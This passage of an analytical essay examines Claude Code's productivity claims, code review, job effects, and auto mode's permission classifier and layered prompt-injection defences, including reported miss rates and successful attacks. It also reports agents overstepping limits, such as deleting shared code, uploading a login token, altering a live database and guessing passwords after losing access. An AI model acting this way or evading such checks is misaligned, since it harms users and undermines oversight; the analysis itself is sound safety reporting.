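In June 2026, a US export-control order created a natural experiment on whether developers get more done with a stronger model. It cut off access to Claude Fable 5 three days after users first got it, and for 19 days most of them fell back on Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a leading coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these developers on GitHub. The share of their pull requests that they merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, a difference that could easily be chance. In a separate comparison around other model upgrades, developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week, which could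 also be chance.

Hua compared one strong model with another, so the study doesn't show how either compares with working without AI. The measure also had little room to rise, since more than 90 percent of the pull requests were merged anyway. The older model may already have been good enough for much everyday programming, which would be fairly favourable to Cherny's claim. Or Fable 5 may have written better code, but the improvement didn't show up in a count of merged changes.

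Results outside Cherny's kind of programming are more mixed. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), engineers at a robotics company tried an agent over two days, and it did worst on the tasks where the researchers had expected it to do best. The engineers' inexperience with agents was a major factor. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites an August survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 25 percent of organizations had at least doubled their productivity and 30 percent had become less productive.

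The best outside support for Cherny comes from projects that resemble his. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code. It used AI models to estimate how long the work would take an experienced developer without AI, and found that on a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth. Cherny's favourite example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude rewrite it in another programming language in six days, a job Cherny estimated would take a human team about a year. Lichtenberg points out that nobody knows Bun better than Sumner, so few other people could have supervised the job as well.

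Together, the studies make it likely that agents now speed up most programmers who know how to use them. It seems possible for programmers to produce several times as much with agents on a new codebase with good tests, but no controlled study has found a gain anywhere near that large for programmers in general.

### Who checks the code

Once Claude wrote the code, reviewing it became the slow part. At a Fortune conference in June 2026, Cherny said that at Anthropic, several Claude agents with different personas review each pull request together. Fortune's *Anthropic Claude Code creator* (2026) quotes him as saying "we catch pretty much every bug". A person still gave final approval to each change.

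His colleagues gave a more detailed account a few weeks later in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Cat Wu said that for the most critical changes, an engineer responsible for that part of the code still reviews everything by hand. For the "outer layers" of the product, Claude now does the whole review. The team began with human review of everything and, over more than six months, withdrew people only from files where the automated reviewer was catching every problem. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of tests that future versions of the reviewer must pass.

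This is a sensible way to build trust, but it implies a more modest claim than Cherny's. If the reviewer caught pretty much every bug, the team would have less reason to keep people on the critical parts. The method also relies on bugs that got through, so it is weakest against kinds of failure that have not happened yet.

Claude Code has had such failures. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included the product's source code in a public release, and blamed human error in packaging, not a break-in. An agent that reviews changes to the code would not necessarily check what goes into the package. In April, after weeks of complaints that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic published a post-mortem that traced the problems to three changes: a lower default setting for how much the model thinks, an instruction to keep answers short, and a change with a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier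 reasoning. The bug had passed both human and automated review. Cherny spoke two months later, and the reviewing agents may have improved by then, but the episode shows that it is hard to know what a reviewer has missed.

Most programmers have far weaker checks than Anthropic. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from Hua's study, authors merged 95 percent of their own changes, and 90 percent of the pull requests had no approval from any other account. The typical wait before merging was under half an hour. Many of these were personal projects, where this is normal, but a merged pull request is still poor evidence that anyone examined the code.

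People who let an agent write their code may also become worse at checking it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, randomly giving them either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets. Those with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. When they had to extend that code without the agent, they did only slightly better than the others, despite starting from better code. The evidence is limited to students using GPT-4.1, an old model, on one short task. Cherny does not think the loss of such skills matters much in the long run. He compares it to the move from punch cards to modern languages, and told Rachitsky that understanding the layer beneath one's work would help for another year or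 so. In the meantime, his team's manual reviews depend on people who have that understanding.

### What the two men expect for jobs

In July 2025, Mann said he expected AI to affect some jobs differently from others. He thought teams with AI would do much more in fields with plenty of useful work left to do, such as software. He said Anthropic was "definitely not slowing down on hiring" and that he had never met a manager at a growing company who wanted fewer people. But he expected "a lot of displacement" in lower-skill jobs and in work with less room for improvement. In customer service, AI was already resolving 82 percent of one partner's requests without a person, though he hoped this would free staff for harder cases. He was much less reassuring about the long run, saying that "at some point, it's coming for all of us", including himself.

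Cherny expects the disruption to start with his own profession. In February 2026 he predicted that the title "software engineer" would start to disappear by the end of the year, with "builder" replacing it in some places, and that the change would be "painful for a lot of people". He expected it to affect product managers, designers and data scientists next. He told Platformer that many companies will need fewer engineers because each engineer gets more done, and that others will hire more because they can now take on more projects. His own team was short of good engineers. That February, someone asked him why Anthropic still hired developers if Claude wrote the code. He answered, in a post that Willison quotes, that someone "has to prompt the Claudes", and that people still had to deal with customers and other teams and choose the next project.

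Mann and Cherny agree that engineers are still worth hiring, but they differ on who is at risk first and on the long-term outcome. Mann saw lower-skill work as the most exposed and could hardly imagine capitalism surviving in its present form in twenty years. Cherny talks mostly about the next few years, and predicts that in three years 100 times as many people will be writing code or using agents to write it. That can't be a forecast of jobs, because he told the Fortune audience that about 50 million people could code in the past, and 100 times as many would be five billion, more than half of humanity. Most of them would be making software for themselves or as a small part of other work, so the prediction could come true even if the number of paid programmers fell.

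It is not yet clear from employment data whether AI is reducing jobs for software engineers. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) reports that openings for entry-level software engineers have declined as AI has written more code, but that there may be other causes. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent since late 2022, while older developers had fared better. This is consistent with AI replacing beginners first. Martha Gimbel, an economist at Yale's Budget Lab, disagrees that AI has already disrupted the labour market. Her team found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived, and that some of the shift had begun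 before ChatGPT was released.

The two findings are compatible, because young programmers are too small a group to move national totals. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also explain part of their losses. Both studies came out before November 2025, when Cherny stopped writing code by hand, so neither can show how the newer agents have affected the profession.

### The economic Turing test

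Mann uses the economic Turing test, which he says he did not invent, to judge when AI has changed the economy as a whole. An employer takes on an agent for a particular job for one to three months. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that job. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it could pass for about half of all jobs, weighted by pay, though he said the exact threshold does not matter much.

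Weighting by pay means that a job counts for more when many people do it or when it pays well. Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers in five jobs:

| Job | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 200 | $150,000 | $30 million |
| Customer service agent | 300 | $40,000 | $12 million |
| Nurse | 150 | $80,000 | $12 million |
| Cook | 250 | $40,000 | $10 million |
| Bookkeeper | 100 | $60,000 | $6 million |
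| **All jobs** | **1,000** | | **$70 million** |

The threshold is $35 million, half of all pay. If AI passed the test for customer service agents, cooks and bookkeepers, it could do the jobs of 650 people, but they earn only $28 million, or 40 percent of all pay. If it passed for programmers and bookkeepers, it could do the jobs of just 300 people, but they earn $36 million, or 51 percent. By Mann's measure, only the second case counts as transformative AI, even though more than twice as many people could lose their jobs in the first. His test is therefore a better measure of how much of the economy AI could take over than of how many people it would hurt.

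Passing the test also requires more than the coding ability Cherny describes. A model could write all of a team's code and still fail as a software engineer, because the employer would also expect it to choose sensible projects and work with other people. Anthropic's continued hiring suggests that Claude does not yet pass for the jobs on Cherny's own team. But a company can cut jobs before any model passes. If one engineer with agents does the work of three, the company may dismiss the other two.

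Nobody runs Mann's test on a large scale. The nearest published measure is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for and counts how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

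This is very fast progress on paid work, much of it outside programming. But a freelance project starts after the client has decided what they want, and it ends on delivery. An employee also has to notice what needs doing, remember what the team agreed last month and deal with the consequences of earlier mistakes. Reliability matters more in employment too, because a client can reject one bad project and hire someone else, while an employer would probably not keep someone whose work was acceptable on only 41 percent of assignments.

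## How much a coding agent should do without asking

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed any file or ran any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as "purposefully conservative", and it suited the early models. Cat Wu told Willison that she used to read every permission prompt extremely carefully and often said no. Since then, Anthropic has handed most of these decisions to a second model, in a setting called auto mode. Anthropic's staff began using auto mode in January 2026, and the public got it in March. In August it became the default on most plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

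### Why people stop reading the prompts

A long task can produce dozens of permission prompts, nearly all for harmless commands such as running the tests. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, so they do object when a request seems worth reading.

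Many users avoided permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and almost half of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had written standing approvals, many broad enough to let it run nearly anything.

Cherny's case for auto mode starts from this behaviour. In a May 2026 podcast interview, translated in Huxiu's *Claude Code负责人谈爆发式增长背后的80倍需求与Agent革命* (2026), he said that having a second Claude check each action had proved safer in tests than having a tired person approve it.

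### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Suppose the online shop's programmer turns on auto mode and asks Claude to correct the free-delivery rule:

1. Claude searches and reads the shop's files. These actions can't change anything, so they go ahead without a check. A detector scans the text that comes back, and if something looks like an attempt to hijack Claude, it adds a warning.
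2. Claude edits the file that sets delivery fees. Edits inside the project also go ahead, because the programmer can review and undo them later.
3. Claude runs the tests. This is a command, so it goes to the classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow it. A quick first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a second stage reasons about the same action more carefully.
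4. The tests fail because the database rejects Claude's password, and Claude starts searching other folders for one that works. The classifier blocks the search, since the programmer never authorized it.
5. Claude receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to stop and ask the programmer.

The classifier reads the programmer's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Claude's explanations therefore can't lead it to a bad decision, and an attacker's text can't reach it directly. But it sometimes lacks information it needs to judge an action. For example, if Claude cancels "job 12", the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked that number up or invented it.

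### What the error rates mean

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real actions by its staff and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The full system blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions and missed 17 percent of the cases of overreach. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

Suppose Claude takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful overreach and 990 are harmless. (The share of harmful actions is invented, and is probably much lower in practice.) On average, Anthropic's rates would give these results:

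| | Harmful actions that go ahead | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 0 |
| First stage alone | 0.7 | 84 |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 4 |

The second stage removes 80 needless interruptions but lets through one more harmful action. Anthropic accepted this because constant interruptions would lead people to switch the checks off again. The 17 percent miss rate is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

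In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise skip the checks, and said it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. By August, the company was ready to make auto mode the default for nearly everyone, because it had evidence that few people review carefully. A research vendor had given 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 prompts.

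Developers may be more careful with their own projects than the testers were in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. But the gap is so large that auto mode would probably still do better. Adding a person to auto mode would hardly have helped, since the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

Evidence from real use also favors auto mode, though less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

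Auto mode did much worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation according to its abstract. The researchers wrote 128 tasks with clear goals but deliberately ambiguous limits on what the agent could do. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, auto mode missed 81 percent of overreaching actions (115 of 142) and blocked almost 20 percent of harmless ones. It missed so many partly because its classifier doesn't check edits inside the project, but it also missed about 70 percent of overreaching actions of the kinds it does check.

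These tasks are harder than ordinary work, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial cases, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 percent after improvements. Still, the stress test suggests that auto mode is much better at recognizing an obviously dangerous command than at working out what a vague instruction permits.

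### Can anyone still hijack Claude?

Prompt injection is text hidden in a file or web page to make an agent follow an outsider's instructions. The text might be an instruction for Claude to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Cherny relies on three layers of defence against it. Anthropic trains the model to distinguish the user's instructions from text it comes across. A detector looks for patterns of activity inside the model that appear during an injection. Auto mode then checks any action the model tries to take.

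In July 2026, the day after Anthropic released Opus 5, Cherny said at Y Combinator's Startup School that with these three layers the company could no longer demonstrate a successful injection, according to Huxiu's Chinese transcript.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, partly supports him. In a test of 129 situations involving a web browser, no attack succeeded with auto mode on, while 3.7 percent of attempts succeeded with no safeguards. In a coding test, attackers made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the detector on, about 14 of the 8,000 attempts (0.18 percent) succeeded, but these included at least one success in four of the 40 scenarios, so a persistent attacker still had some success. The coding test did not include auto mode's check on actions, the third of Cherny's layers.

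Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, attacked each of three Claude models in auto mode 720 times, and none of the attacks succeeded. However, the attacks had been developed against an older model, and real attackers can adapt to the current one. On 26 August, about a month after Cherny's talk, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four of every five runs. Crosley describes them in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

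Rehberger's samples were tiny, and he warned against reading them as a general success rate, but they show that some injections still worked against Opus 5. Cherny may have accurately reported what Anthropic could do at the time, but his claim was not evidence that nobody else could do better.

Using a newer model does not necessarily remove the problem. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 notes that some of the model's safeguards pass requests to the older Opus 4.8, which was much easier to attack in the coding test than Opus 5.

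Defenses against prompt injection have still improved greatly. In February 2026, attackers given 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through the screen succeeded 57.1 percent of the time, even with safeguards on, VentureBeat reported. In a similar test in July, attackers succeeded in one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5. Schneier (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing every injection is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific kinds.

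### Mann's standard for trusting an agent

Mann set a higher bar in July 2025, when he told Lenny Rachitsky that Anthropic had offered computer use only to developers because a consumer version had not met the company's safety standards. Computer use lets a model operate a computer much as a person would. Mann also said that giving an agent all of a user's credentials would require basically solving safety.

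The following month, Anthropic began a limited preview of the browser extension now called Claude in Chrome. Its safeguards were weak. When Anthropic later tested them with the Sonnet 4 model against an attacker that combined many techniques, 10.7 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 13.8 percent without safeguards. Anthropic released the extension more widely in November, after better safeguards and the new Opus 4.5 model had reduced the rate to 1.4 percent, though it acknowledged that even 1 percent was a "meaningful risk".

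Cowork, which can work with a user's files and applications, followed in January 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the next month. Browser attacks on the model still succeeded in 7.43 percent of test cases with safeguards on, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures.

Cherny told the podcast that by May he had already given Cowork access to his email and calendar and asked it to plan a trip with five stops. It found two journeys in his email that he had forgotten, corrected several dates, and within an hour had booked eight flights and five hotels, though one of the hotels was in the wrong part of town. This kind of access worried Mann, but finding the forgotten journeys depended on it, which shows why people want to grant it.

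Anthropic relaxed Mann's standard with these releases and has since replaced it. He had asked whether an agent was safe enough for consumers to use at all. The company now asks whether auto mode is safer than an ordinary user clicking through prompts, which is a much easier standard to meet. Opus 5's browser results come close to what Mann seemed to want for computer use, but safety is not basically solved. In its October review, METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities.

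The company has also found ways to give agents less access. Wu described a system in which Claude can use a password for an outside service without ever seeing it. Claude Tag, a version that works in a team's Slack channels, can have its own account, so it doesn't need to use an employee's. These measures limit the damage from a mistake even when every other safeguard fails.

### Agents that run for weeks

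Auto mode matters more as agents work for longer, because people can't keep approving every action for hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that the longest 0.1 percent of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong.

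Cherny works on a far larger scale. By his account he runs hundreds or thousands of agents, and on some days tens of thousands. He writes loops, which are instructions that prompt Claude repeatedly without him, and has one Claude prompt others. Every day, 20 to 30 automatic jobs delete unused parts of Anthropic's own code and add missing tests.

In the July talk, Cherny said that Claude rewrote Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days from a single prompt, although an earlier account gave six days. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* credits Opus 5 with the rewrite, but Willison found that Anthropic had apparently shipped the Rust version to users on 17 June, more than a month before it released that model. The newsletter also mentions that someone steered the work, so Claude was not unsupervised for all 11 days.

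Bun was unusually well suited to this because it had thousands of tests for Claude to check its work against. In another project, Cherny asked Claude to rewrite Anthropic's desktop app in the language Swift and check its work by comparing the two versions pixel by pixel. Claude was still working on it after two weeks. Cherny had given it an empty repository, which limited what it could damage. An agent can use tests like these to check whether a program works, but not whether it had permission to delete something.

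Cherny acknowledges that this carries risks. He told Rachitsky in February that Anthropic releases agents early partly because real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss. That is a good reason to release to a small group first, but early release also means users encounter some problems before Anthropic has fixed them. When an interviewer asked him in June whether the speed of progress worried him, he answered, "Yes … It's one of the big risks for AI," Fortune (2026) reported.

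### Accidents and misuse

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which Claude did more than staff wanted. Claude has deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. In another case, auto mode stopped it from shutting down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. None of these cases involved an attacker. Claude was trying to help, and better programming ability alone would not necessarily have prevented them. During internal use, an early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after losing access to a service.

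In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand payment. That November, the company described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

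Auto mode offers little protection against this kind of misuse because it checks whether an action is what the user wanted, and here the users wanted the break-ins. Anthropic has to rely on the model refusing, on other filters, and on finding and banning the accounts. In tests without those extra safeguards, Opus 5 refused 89 percent of malicious requests in Claude Code.

### Is safer than a person safe enough?

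Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he worries about the 11 percent of dangerous commands it missed in Anthropic's study and about malicious software that looks like a normal part of a project. He wants more independent tests, and would rather run agents where they can't reach any data or tools that could do serious harm.

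The number of actions matters as much as the error rate. In the study, people let through 86 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11 percent, about an eighth as many. If auto mode encourages someone to run eight times as many agents on similar work, about as many dangerous commands will get through as before. Cherny's thousands of agents are far more than an eightfold increase, so more would get through unless the models attempt dangerous actions much less often. They may well do so, and the work may be worth some added risk, but the comparison with a tired person doesn't show either.

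Copies of the same classifier may also all miss the same attack, whereas tired programmers will miss different things on different days. Anthropic warns in its system card that a single piece of text on a public web page could compromise any agent that reads it. Backslash Security, which sells security products, asks whether one AI model can be trusted to guard another.

Anthropic responds by having the layers check different things. The detector examines what comes in and the classifier examines what Claude tries to do, so an attack has to beat both. If each missed one attack in ten, one in a hundred would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, but one in ten would if they missed the same attacks. Anthropic's tests suggest that the combination works well against the attacks the company has tried, but Rehberger's results show that someone can find one that beats every layer.

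For ordinary coding in a project with backups, auto mode is probably the better choice for most people. The case for it is much weaker when the agent can reach a hospital's records or a company's live systems, where one mistake could outweigh years of saved time. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to such systems, but this will work only if reviews are rare enough that people keep reading the changes.
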